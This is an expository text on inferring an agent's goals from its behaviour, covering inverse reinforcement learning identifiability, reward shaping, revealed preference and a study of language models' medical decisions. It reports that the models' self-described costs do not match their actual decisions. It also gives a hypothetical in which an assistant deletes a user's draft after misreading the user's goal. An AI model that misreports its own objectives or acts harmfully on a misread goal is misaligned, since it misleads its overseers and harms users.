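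### The goal that every action satisfies

The other extreme is a utility function that gives everything the same value. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe it as a pathological solution because it makes all actions optimal, which means no behaviour can contradict it. A simplicity prior also favours it, since it is about as short as a program can be.

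A goal can make an action optimal without predicting it. Under a constant utility function, all four moves tie for best, so the likelihood formula divides the probability equally among them. If a path has ten moves, each the only best one for reaching the magenta balloon, the magenta goal gives the path a probability of 1/11. The constant goal gives it 1/11 × 1/4¹⁰, about a million times less. In general, over *T* moves, the constant goal's log-likelihood is *T* ln 4 lower than that of a goal under which each move is the only best one. Each move therefore offsets two bits of description length, so a goal that takes 20 more bits to write ties with the constant goal after ten such moves and scores higher after that.

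A utility function that is constant except in one place can still be informative. The maze experiments define a balloon goal as a reward of 1 in a single cell and 0 everywhere else. With a discount for delay, this reward determines the best moves from every cell that has a route to the balloon.

A method that tests only whether the observed behaviour is optimal has no such protection, so Ng and Russell's algorithms need an extra rule. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the rule selects the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This excludes the constant function whenever something else fits, but the rule is a convention, because the behaviour gives no evidence that the system's actual reward is the one that separates the policies most sharply.

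### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even after an observer has ruled out the path-copying goals and the constant one, and has settled on magenta as the goal, countless other utility functions fit the behaviour equally well.

The simplest way to get another utility function that fits the same behaviour is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the same actions remain best, so behaviour doesn't change. Under softmax, multiplying the rewards by 100 and dividing β by 100 gives the same probabilities. An observer who has no other way to know β therefore can't tell whether the system has a strong desire that it pursues sloppily or a mild one that it pursues carefully.

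Potential-based shaping changes the reward more drastically. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state, with 0 for states where the run ends, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s′* to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Take a corridor with three cells called Start, Middle and Balloon. From Start the triangle can stay or step to Middle. From Middle it can step back or go on to Balloon, where the run ends. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 for Middle and 0 for the other cells, the rewards are as follows.

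| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to Middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to Start | 0 | −5 |
| Middle to Balloon | 1 | −4 |

The shaped column looks like the goal of a system that likes the middle cell and dislikes the balloon, yet it leads to the same moves as the original reward. Going from Start to Balloon is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Stepping into Middle and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the triangle gains nothing by repeating this. At Middle, going on beats turning back by 0.19 under both functions. The bonus for entering a cell always cancels the penalty for leaving it, once that penalty is discounted by a step, leaving only a shift of −Φ at the starting cell, which is the same for every route. Because the gaps between actions also stay the same, softmax errors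 can't be used to distinguish the two functions either.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this kind of shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Engineers use it to speed up learning by rewarding progress. It also makes goals harder to infer, because the same optimal behaviour fits both the original reward and the shaped one.

Cao and colleagues asked which rewards are compatible with a given policy, and found all of them. Their observer is in an ideal position, with perfect knowledge of the policy, the environment and the discount factor. The system maximises its reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping its choices varied. Its best policy is then a form of softmax, with λ in the role of 1/β. They prove that for any choice of a number *v*(*s*) for each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π and makes *v*(*s*)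 the value of being in state *s*:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The policy therefore gives no information about *v*. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined. In a maze with 100 open cells and four moves, the reward function has 400 numbers, and even an endless record of behaviour supplies only 300.

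If *v* is 0 everywhere, the formula reduces to λ ln π(*a*|*s*). A triangle that goes up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 would then get rewards of −0.11 and −2.30 for the moves themselves (at λ = 1), regardless of the balloon. A system with this reward never has to look ahead, because its habitual moves are themselves rewarded. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. So even perfect data can't distinguish a system planning its way to a balloon from one acting out of habit, unless the observer has other grounds for excluding one of them.

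Later work has mostly found the same ambiguity in wider settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, and shows that the reward can also take any value in situations the observed behaviour never reaches. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers systems whose preferences shift as a reward gets closer, like a person who plans to save next month's pay and then spends it. Even if such a system foresees these shifts and plans around them, its behaviour determines the reward only up to a modified form of shaping.

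*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value, often 0, for the reward of one reference action in each state. In the corridor, assuming that staying at Start and stepping back from Middle both earn 0 leaves only the original reward. But the *n* missing numbers then come from *n* assumptions. If stepping back is unpleasant, the estimated reward will be wrong but will still fit the behaviour equally well.

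### When the ambiguity matters

How serious this ambiguity is depends on what the observer wants the reward for. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a kind of data is sufficient for a use exactly when any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer in that use. The paper also shows that processing can't remove ambiguity, because anything computed from a policy will be the same for every reward that produces that policy.

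Besides rescaling and shaping, Skalse and colleagues describe a change to rewards that matters when moves have uncertain outcomes. They call it S′-redistribution, because it moves reward around among the possible next states *s′*. Suppose a move leads to the red or the blue balloon with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for red and 1 for blue, 2 and 0, or 10 and −8 all average 1, so the move is equally attractive under each of them. If the probability of red rises to 90%, the averages become 1, 1.8 and 8.2, and the move is no longer equally attractive under all three.

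The table applies their condition to some common uses. It assumes that the observer records a reward for each combination of state, action and next state, and that the discount factor stays the same.

| Use of the fitted reward | Rescaling | Shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Finding the best policy after the odds change | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
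| Ranking complete runs from the same start | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Ranking short fragments of runs | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Reading off what the system likes at each step | Sizes lost | Harmful | Harmful |

The last row matters most for inferring goals. Any of the equivalent rewards will do for getting a robot to copy a skill, but someone who reads the shaped column in the corridor as a list of likes and dislikes will conclude that the triangle hates balloons. The row above suggests a partial remedy. If the observer could get the system to compare short fragments, such as stepping to Middle and staying at Start, it would be indifferent between them under the original reward but not under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also determine the reward up to a constant.

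All this assumes that the record shows how often the system makes each mistake. If it shows only which actions are best, many more rewards fit. In a maze where the magenta balloon, worth 1, is never more than 20 moves away, the best moves can be the same whether the blue balloon is worth 0.1, 0 or −5. If someone removes the magenta balloon, the triangle will go to the blue one if it is worth 0.1, have nothing to pursue if it is worth 0, and keep away if it is worth −5. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in all but the most trivial environments, some pairs of rewards agree on every optimal action but rank other policies differently. This is because a finite environment allows only finitely many patterns of best actions, but uncountably many rewards that rank the policies differently.

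Epsilon-greedy choice treats all errors alike, so the pattern of errors gives no evidence about a system's second choices. Softmax does use that pattern as evidence, but this works only if the system makes mistakes less often when they lose more utility.

### Is "it maximises some utility function" an empty claim?

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, an observer can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the idea that theorems about coherent choice, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that advanced AI will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the argument that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises one and not all behaviour is goal-directed.

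The comment presents this as technically sound but incomplete. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Grace takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As the title indicates, Grace argues for a pressure towards such behaviour, which is compatible with Shah's two premises because a pressure can exist even if no theorem guarantees the result.

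The usual example of such a pressure is a trader who pays a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. The trader ends up with a banana again and is three pennies poorer. A utility function over whole histories could make this optimal by rewarding the round trip itself. But evolution and most AI training select systems by their results, and they tend to weed out systems that waste resources this way. That is a good reason to give such functions a low prior weight, but it depends on a fact about where the system came from, which the theorems don't establish.

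Allowing only some utility functions would give the claim content, but a commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that three such restrictions would each exclude human values or conceivable AI values. Requiring low complexity would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world would also exclude them, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that a human could understand the function might exclude the values of an AI that extrapolated the values of octopuses, since the result could be quite alien.

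The objection about history points to a real drawback, but restricting utilities to states rules out more than one might expect. Suppose the triangle runs clockwise round a block of four cells, A, B, C and D, in open space. At A it goes to B when it could have gone to D, and at C it goes to D when it could have gone to B. If each cell has one fixed value however the triangle got there, circling can be the single best policy only if B is worth more than D and D is worth more than B, which is impossible. The nearest candidate is a goal of staying inside the block, which makes clockwise and anticlockwise moves equally good. Over 25 moves that goal has a log loss of 25 ln 2 + ln 26, or about 20.6, before adding the penalty for its prior weight. The device description is still preferred because its loss is lower, at about 18.

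The same restriction rules out most of the shaped rewards in the three-cell corridor. If the reward can depend only on the cell the triangle enters, entering Start must always give the same reward. The shaped column breaks this rule because it gives 0 for staying at Start and −5 for returning to it. One family of alternatives remains, including a function that gives −0.1 for each step that doesn't reach the balloon and 0 for reaching it. The observer can now rule out that the triangle hates balloons, but still can't tell whether it wants the balloon or just dislikes being anywhere else.

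It works better to penalize complex goals than to exclude them. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to write starts with a penalty of 693 nats of log loss. If it predicts each move better than the best device by 0.5 nats, it makes up the penalty in about 1,400 moves. Complicated human values could therefore outscore the best device on a long enough record. A goal that copies an arbitrary path can never make up its penalty, because every further move adds two bits to its length and the goal accounts for at most two bits of behaviour per move. If the path follows a short rule, as circling does, a device can use the same rule.

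### Choices that no utility function fits

Another reply to the charge of emptiness is to test the claim in situations where behaviour could contradict it. Suppose someone prefers £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, this preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of £1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of £5 million. Suppose the same person also prefers a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. This implies that 0.10 times the utility of £5 million is the greater of the two. Many people make both choices, a pattern known as the Allais paradox, and no utility function of money fits both.

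Ordinary purchases can also rule out utility functions, without lotteries. For example, a buyer spends 5 on one apple and two pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. Later, apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the buyer spends 5 on two apples and one pear. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 4. At the first prices, the buyer could have spent the same 5 on 2.5 apples and 1.25 pears, which is more of both fruits than the second basket contains. If more fruit is always better, the first basket must therefore have a higher utility than the second. By the same reasoning, the later purchase implies that the second basket has a higher utility than the first, so no increasing utility function fits both purchases.

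The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the theorem as follows. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such choices links the two. The choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference if, whenever one basket is revealed preferred to another in this way, the buyer did not choose the other at a time when the first would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal. (Concave means that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

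One can check this with a set of inequalities. Let $x_t$ be the basket that the buyer chose at prices $p_t$. The theorem requires utility numbers $u_t$ and positive weights $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

For the fruit buyer, the other basket was cheaper by 1 both times, so the conditions are $u_2-u_1\le-\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible with positive weights. Andrews also describes the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how inconsistent a buyer's choices are. Suppose a basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the choices contain no contradiction. A consistent buyer scores 1, and the fruit buyer scores 4/5.

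The test assumes that more is better, since otherwise a constant utility function would fit any purchases. It also assumes that utility doesn't depend on the date or the price. The fruit buyer's tastes may have changed between the two visits, or the buyer may enjoy pears more when they are expensive, and a utility function that included the date or the price would remove the contradiction. Finally, each budget must allow some purchases that the other doesn't. If prices stay the same and only income rises, a buyer who always spends everything can't violate the axiom, so passing the test is not evidence that the buyer's choices are consistent.

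Even when the buyer passes a demanding test, many utility functions can still fit the choices. Andrews notes that the fitted utility is not unique, and that coherence doesn't restrict which objective lies behind the choices. If the two fruit purchases are swapped, the buyer takes two apples and one pear when pears are expensive, and one apple and two pears when apples are expensive, spending 4 each time. These purchases no longer contradict each other. With *x* apples and *y* pears, the utility √(*xy*) fits both purchases, and so does the smaller of *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y*. But if apples cost 1, pears cost 3 and the buyer has 6 to spend, the first function predicts three apples and one pear, while the second predicts six apples and no pears.

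## Separating goals from beliefs and mistakes

An average chess player playing a grandmaster wants to win but will almost certainly lose. Anyone watching can tell that the player is trying to win, even though many of the moves are bad. Each move depends on what the player wants, what they believe about the position, and how well they can work out the consequences. The record contains only the moves, so an observer who misjudges the player's beliefs or skill will often misjudge the goal too.

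The common choice models treat mistakes as random, but a weak player's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the player finds the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks equally among three natural-looking alternatives. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.6 spreads the errors over all 29 other moves, including the ones that give away the queen, so each natural-looking error gets a probability of about 0.02. Someone who knew the player's habits would give it 0.2. Epsilon-greedy's log loss is therefore about 2.3 nats higher per error, or about 54 nats higher over a game with 24 such errors.

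Worse, a repeated error can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the grandmaster offers a poisoned pawn in each of ten games, one whose capture loses by force several moves later, and the player takes it every time. If the player wants to win, the model with ε = 0.6 gives each capture a probability of 0.02, which is lower than if the player chose at random among 30 moves. If the player wants to collect pawns, every capture is a best move. Softmax makes the problem worse because it assigns the lowest probabilities to the worst errors. From these ten moves, an observer would confidently conclude that the player cares about pawns and not about winning, and ten more games with the same trap would increase that confidence.

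### Any goal fits if the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows neither a system's goal nor how the system falls short of it. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the choice model and the system's beliefs and blind spots. If *p* is the planner and *R* is the reward function, the system's policy is π = *p*(*R*). The observer knows π perfectly and has to work out *p* and *R*.

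This is impossible without further assumptions, and the proof takes one line. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward it receives. So every reward is compatible with every behaviour, much as strange enough beliefs could justify running in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate pairs that would account for the triangle's walk to the magenta balloon, or for anything else:

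| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest |

The second pair combines a path-copying goal with a perfectly rational planner, and the third has a perfectly anti-rational planner. Whichever pair is correct also has a negated version, because a person who skilfully pursues *R* behaves exactly like one who pursues −*R* and makes the worst possible decision every time.

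The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred goal to help. Suppose a helper can open one of two doors but can't tell whether the person values the left one at 1 and the right one at −1, or the reverse. A wrong guess leaves the person 2 units worse off than a correct one. Tossing a coin leaves them 1 unit worse off on average whichever is true, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that generalises this to show that, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

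A prior that favours short programs was some protection against path-copying goals, so one might hope that it would also rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a short wrapper. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few bits of the minimum. Penalising running time doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer than the policy does. (This planner is really a device description under another name.)

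### How far the theorem reaches

The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, but the intended pair, which matches people's judgements about what counts as a mistake, could be just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Their support for this is mostly qualitative. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An account of these people's goals and biases would have to specify how strong the effect was for each person, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When researchers asked about choices like those in the Allais paradox, participants gave different answers and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

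Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy takes 1,000 bits, and the wrapper that turns it into a reward-ignoring planner takes another 10. If the shortest way to compute the policy is to run the person's real planner on their real goal, the intended pair also takes about 1,000 bits, and a simplicity prior favours it over the degenerate pair by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. If human judgements about rationality add 100 bits to the intended pair, the prior favours the degenerate pair by 2⁹⁰. Armstrong and Mindermann treat differences below some small constant as ties, but even ten bits would be decisive here, because both pairs predict the same behaviour and no observation could shift the odds. Which pair the prior favours also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the intended pair is a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable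 language.

The negated pair is a harder problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" and reversing the sign of the reward takes a few bits at most, and which version is shorter depends on the arbitrary choice of language.

The agents-and-devices test has a mild form of this ambiguity because it averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, and an agent with an error rate near 1 avoids the best action almost every time. In one example, a triangle can only move forward or back along a corridor. Under the hypothesis that it wants to reach the balloon, walking away from the balloon for *T* steps has probability 1/(*T* + 1), the same as walking straight towards it for *T* steps. With four possible moves the problem is smaller, because each wrong step reduces the probability by another factor of 3. Capping the error rate at the level of random choice would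 remove the ambiguity, but this assumes the system does at least as well as chance.

One objection is that the same argument would cast doubt on the laws of physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, but one could equally well write down "laws" that output the whole history whatever the initial conditions are. Those laws would also be within a few bits of the shortest description, yet nobody doubts gravity because of them. The comparison weakens the suggestion that human preferences are uniquely hard to determine. But physicists can set up different initial conditions and check that the same laws still hold, an option the observer in the theorem doesn't have. The equivalent for preferences would be to give someone a known goal, for example by paying them, and see how they pursue it. Even then, the observer has to assume that the person plans the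 same way when pursuing their own goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't be inferred from the behaviour itself. People routinely agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must share such assumptions. Goal inference is therefore still possible despite the theorem, but every inferred goal depends partly on an assumption about competence.

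### Learning the mistakes from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the harm that a wrong assumption about human biases can do. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random errors can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier but underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later but overestimated it. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that they enjoy long nights of writing. A helpful assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

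Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated twelve demonstrators walking through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly. Five were biased, two by different kinds of impatience, one by short-sightedness, and two by too much or too little confidence about where a move would lead. Each of these six also had a noisy version that chose moves by softmax. They then trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to learn how a demonstrator turned rewards into moves.

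In one version, the researchers gave the network the rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. In another, they gave it no rewards, but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner and then let it adjust its planner and its reward estimates together. The score is the share of the maximum reward obtained by planning perfectly with the inferred reward. The table averages the published results over the six noise-free and the six noisy demonstrators.

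| Method | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes softmax | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns both with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

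Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for the noise-free demonstrators, an exact calculation that assumed perfect planning did even better, although five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning works so well here because the observer can identify the best square as long as a biased walker eventually gets there. They conclude that the neural network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The noisy demonstrators complicate that conclusion, since for them the exact calculation lost half the reward.

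The 3% is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a starting assumption of competence, the network has no basis for choosing among the many compatible pairs of planner and reward. It still predicted moves well. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves. For the perfect planner, the network with no starting assumption got 72% of moves right, and the one that started from perfect planning got 64%. The exact calculation got only 26%, although its inferred reward was worth 98% of the maximum. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all these figures, but ties alone probably don't explain why ranking the methods by prediction exactly reverses their ranking by reward. A wrong planner and a wrong reward can together produce correct predictions, and here they still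 did after the walls moved.

A bias can even help an observer infer someone's goals, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But if the observer doesn't know that the person is an optimist, the same step looks like indifference to falling in.

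### How wrong can the choice model be?

Nobody has an exact model of how people make mistakes, so it matters whether an approximate one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the choice model are harmless. No error is harmless if the observer assumes perfect optimality. If the observer assumes softmax and only needs to know which policies are best for the system, the answer will be right for any system that tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in every situation. The chess player fails this condition, because taking the poisoned pawn is the player's most frequent response. If the observer needs the right ranking of all policies, the only harmless error in the softmax model is a wrong β.

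Neither model guarantees the right answer if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment works. Even a tiny error can matter in the three-cell corridor. Suppose the triangle discounts by 0.9 per step and earns 1 for reaching the balloon, but the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.91. This reward then fits the triangle's straight run perfectly: 45.5 for stepping from Start to Middle, −50 for stepping back, −49 for going on to the balloon, and 0 for staying at Start. It is potential-based shaping with a potential of 50 at Middle, calculated with the wrong discount factor. At the real one, each trip to Middle and back earns 45.5 − 0.9 × 50 = 0.5. Shuttling between the two cells forever is worth about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for going to the balloon, so a triangle that really had the inferred reward would never reach the balloon.

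Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large such errors can get. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when one reverses the other's ranking. In any environment where actions make a difference, even the smallest error in the discount factor or in the observer's model of the environment makes distances of about 0.5 possible. Small errors in the observed policy can be worse, because two nearly identical softmax policies can come from rewards with a distance of almost 1.

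These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they sound. A softmax system with β = 1 picks a balloon 50.025% of the time if it values the balloon at 0.001 more than the alternative, and 49.975% of the time if it values it at 0.001 less. The two rewards are opposites, but an observer would need about 16 million choices to tell either rate from 50% with reasonable confidence. Confusing them would be a small error, though, because a system with so weak a preference hardly has a goal.

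The corridor example also needs rewards of around 50 where a reward of 1 would be enough, and an observer could reasonably give such rewards a low prior weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate set can remove the bad cases. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition has a reward. The four balloon goals in the maze are nearly as simple, which is one reason inference works well there. An observer of people has no comparable list of candidate goals, and Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

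### When a belief looks like a preference

Being wrong about the environment is closely related to being wrong about what the system believes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat her, and it is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call fits two opposite goals, depending on what she believes. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand.

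A medical decision shows the size of the problem. Suppose a doctor treats a patient, and an observer wants to know how bad the doctor thinks it is to miss a case compared with raising a false alarm. If the doctor believes that the probability of illness is *p*, treating has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,c_{FN}>(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $c_{FN}$ is the cost of a missed case (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If the doctor thinks the risk is 0.1, treating implies that a missed case is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the doctor thinks it is 0.5, the ratio need only be above 1. A doctor who is terrified of missing a case and one who overestimates the risk may write the same prescription. More prescriptions won't separate them, but asking each doctor for a probability might.

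Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with language models. They gave the models short descriptions of patients in four medical domains: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. They asked for the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and for a decision (yes, no or defer) in a separate one. The models, all from 2025, were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort.

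Their model of the decisions has three costs, for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. The expected costs of the three decisions are

$$\text{yes: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad \text{no: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad \text{defer: }c_{D}$$

and the softmax choice model, which economists call a logit model, turns them into probabilities, with β = 1 and minus the expected cost as the utility. Take made-up costs of 4 for a false alarm, 16 for a missed case and 0.8 for a deferral. At a risk of 0.1, the expected costs are 3.6 for yes, 1.6 for no and 0.8 for deferring, so the model defers 66% of the time, says no 30% of the time and says yes 4% of the time. Fitting works backwards, by searching for the three costs that make the recorded decisions most probable. Because β and the size of the costs are interchangeable, only the ratios mean anything.

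An observer can infer the relative costs from the risks at which the best decision changes. With these costs, the best decision switches from no to deferring at a risk of $c_D/c_{FN}$ = 0.05, and from deferring to yes at $1-c_D/c_{FP}$ = 0.8. From those two points alone, the observer could work out that a deferral costs 0.2 times as much as a false alarm, and that a missed case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm. If the model reported a risk of 0.05 but acted on a risk of 0.1, the real ratio for a missed case would be 2. The method therefore depends on the model acting on the probability it reports.

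Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports for each case changed them by less than 2%. Random errors mostly cancel out, though, and a consistent gap between the beliefs a model reports and those it acts on is a more serious worry. The way of asking mattered for one model, Llama. When the researchers mentioned the costs while asking for the probability, its ratio of missed-case to false-alarm cost changed by a median of 0.59, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the other models.

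### Do the fitted costs describe the decisions?

Yamin and colleagues scored each set of costs by how often the model made the decision with the lowest expected cost under that set. They scored both the costs that the models reported, in general or for a particular patient, and the costs they had fitted to the models' decisions. They also refitted the costs after adding a probability or a set of costs to the prompt.

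| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported costs, in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Self-reported costs, for the patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Fitted costs, ordinary prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| Fitted costs, model's own probability in the prompt | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
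| Fitted costs, target costs in the prompt | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

With an ordinary prompt, the fitted costs account for between three fifths and four fifths of the decisions. This suggests some consistency, but a model that nearly always makes the same decision can also score highly. Yamin and colleagues report that several models deferred almost every time in some domains. A very low cost of deferral fits almost all of those decisions but shows little about how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the score was 98.6% on diabetes and 70.4% on fever. A rule that always picks the most common decision would be a useful baseline, as uniform guessing was in the maze.

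The costs that the models reported were much worse guides to their decisions than the fitted costs, except in Llama's case, where the patient-specific report nearly matched the fitted costs. All the models rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are poor at describing their own objectives. A milder reading is possible, because the question asked what the relative costs *should* be in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model could answer that sincerely while deciding by a different standard, as many people do. Either way, anyone who relied on the reported costs would have been misled about the decisions.

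The researchers then tried to change the costs by stating target values in the prompt. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, DeepSeek-R1 to move away from it, and Llama to overshoot.

If costs and beliefs are separate parts of how a model decides, an observer should be able to change one in a calculation and predict what happens. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each prompt should reduce the total cost of the model's errors and compared this with the actual reduction. For prompts that stated costs, the correlation was 0.56 when they assumed that the model would adopt the target costs exactly, and 0.91 when they used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. The 0.56 is closer to a real prediction, because the calculation behind the 0.91 already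 includes the decisions it is meant to explain.

When the prompt included an explicit probability, the models deferred less and behaved as though deferral had a higher cost, even when the number was their own earlier estimate. Prompts that supplied the true probability should have been the easier case, since they correct a belief and give no reason to change the costs. With the costs held fixed, however, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised it to 0.75. An observer who had fitted the costs under the ordinary prompt would have attributed to the models a reluctance to commit themselves that largely disappeared when the prompt included a number.

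## Scoring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The agents-and-devices test can give a probability close to 1 for "agent" even to a system that pursues its goal clumsily, like the triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, if the record of its behaviour is long enough. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose measuring the strength of goal pursuit with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system's MEG score for a goal is how much better that goal predicts the system's behaviour than uniform guessing does.

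### The most random policy that does as well

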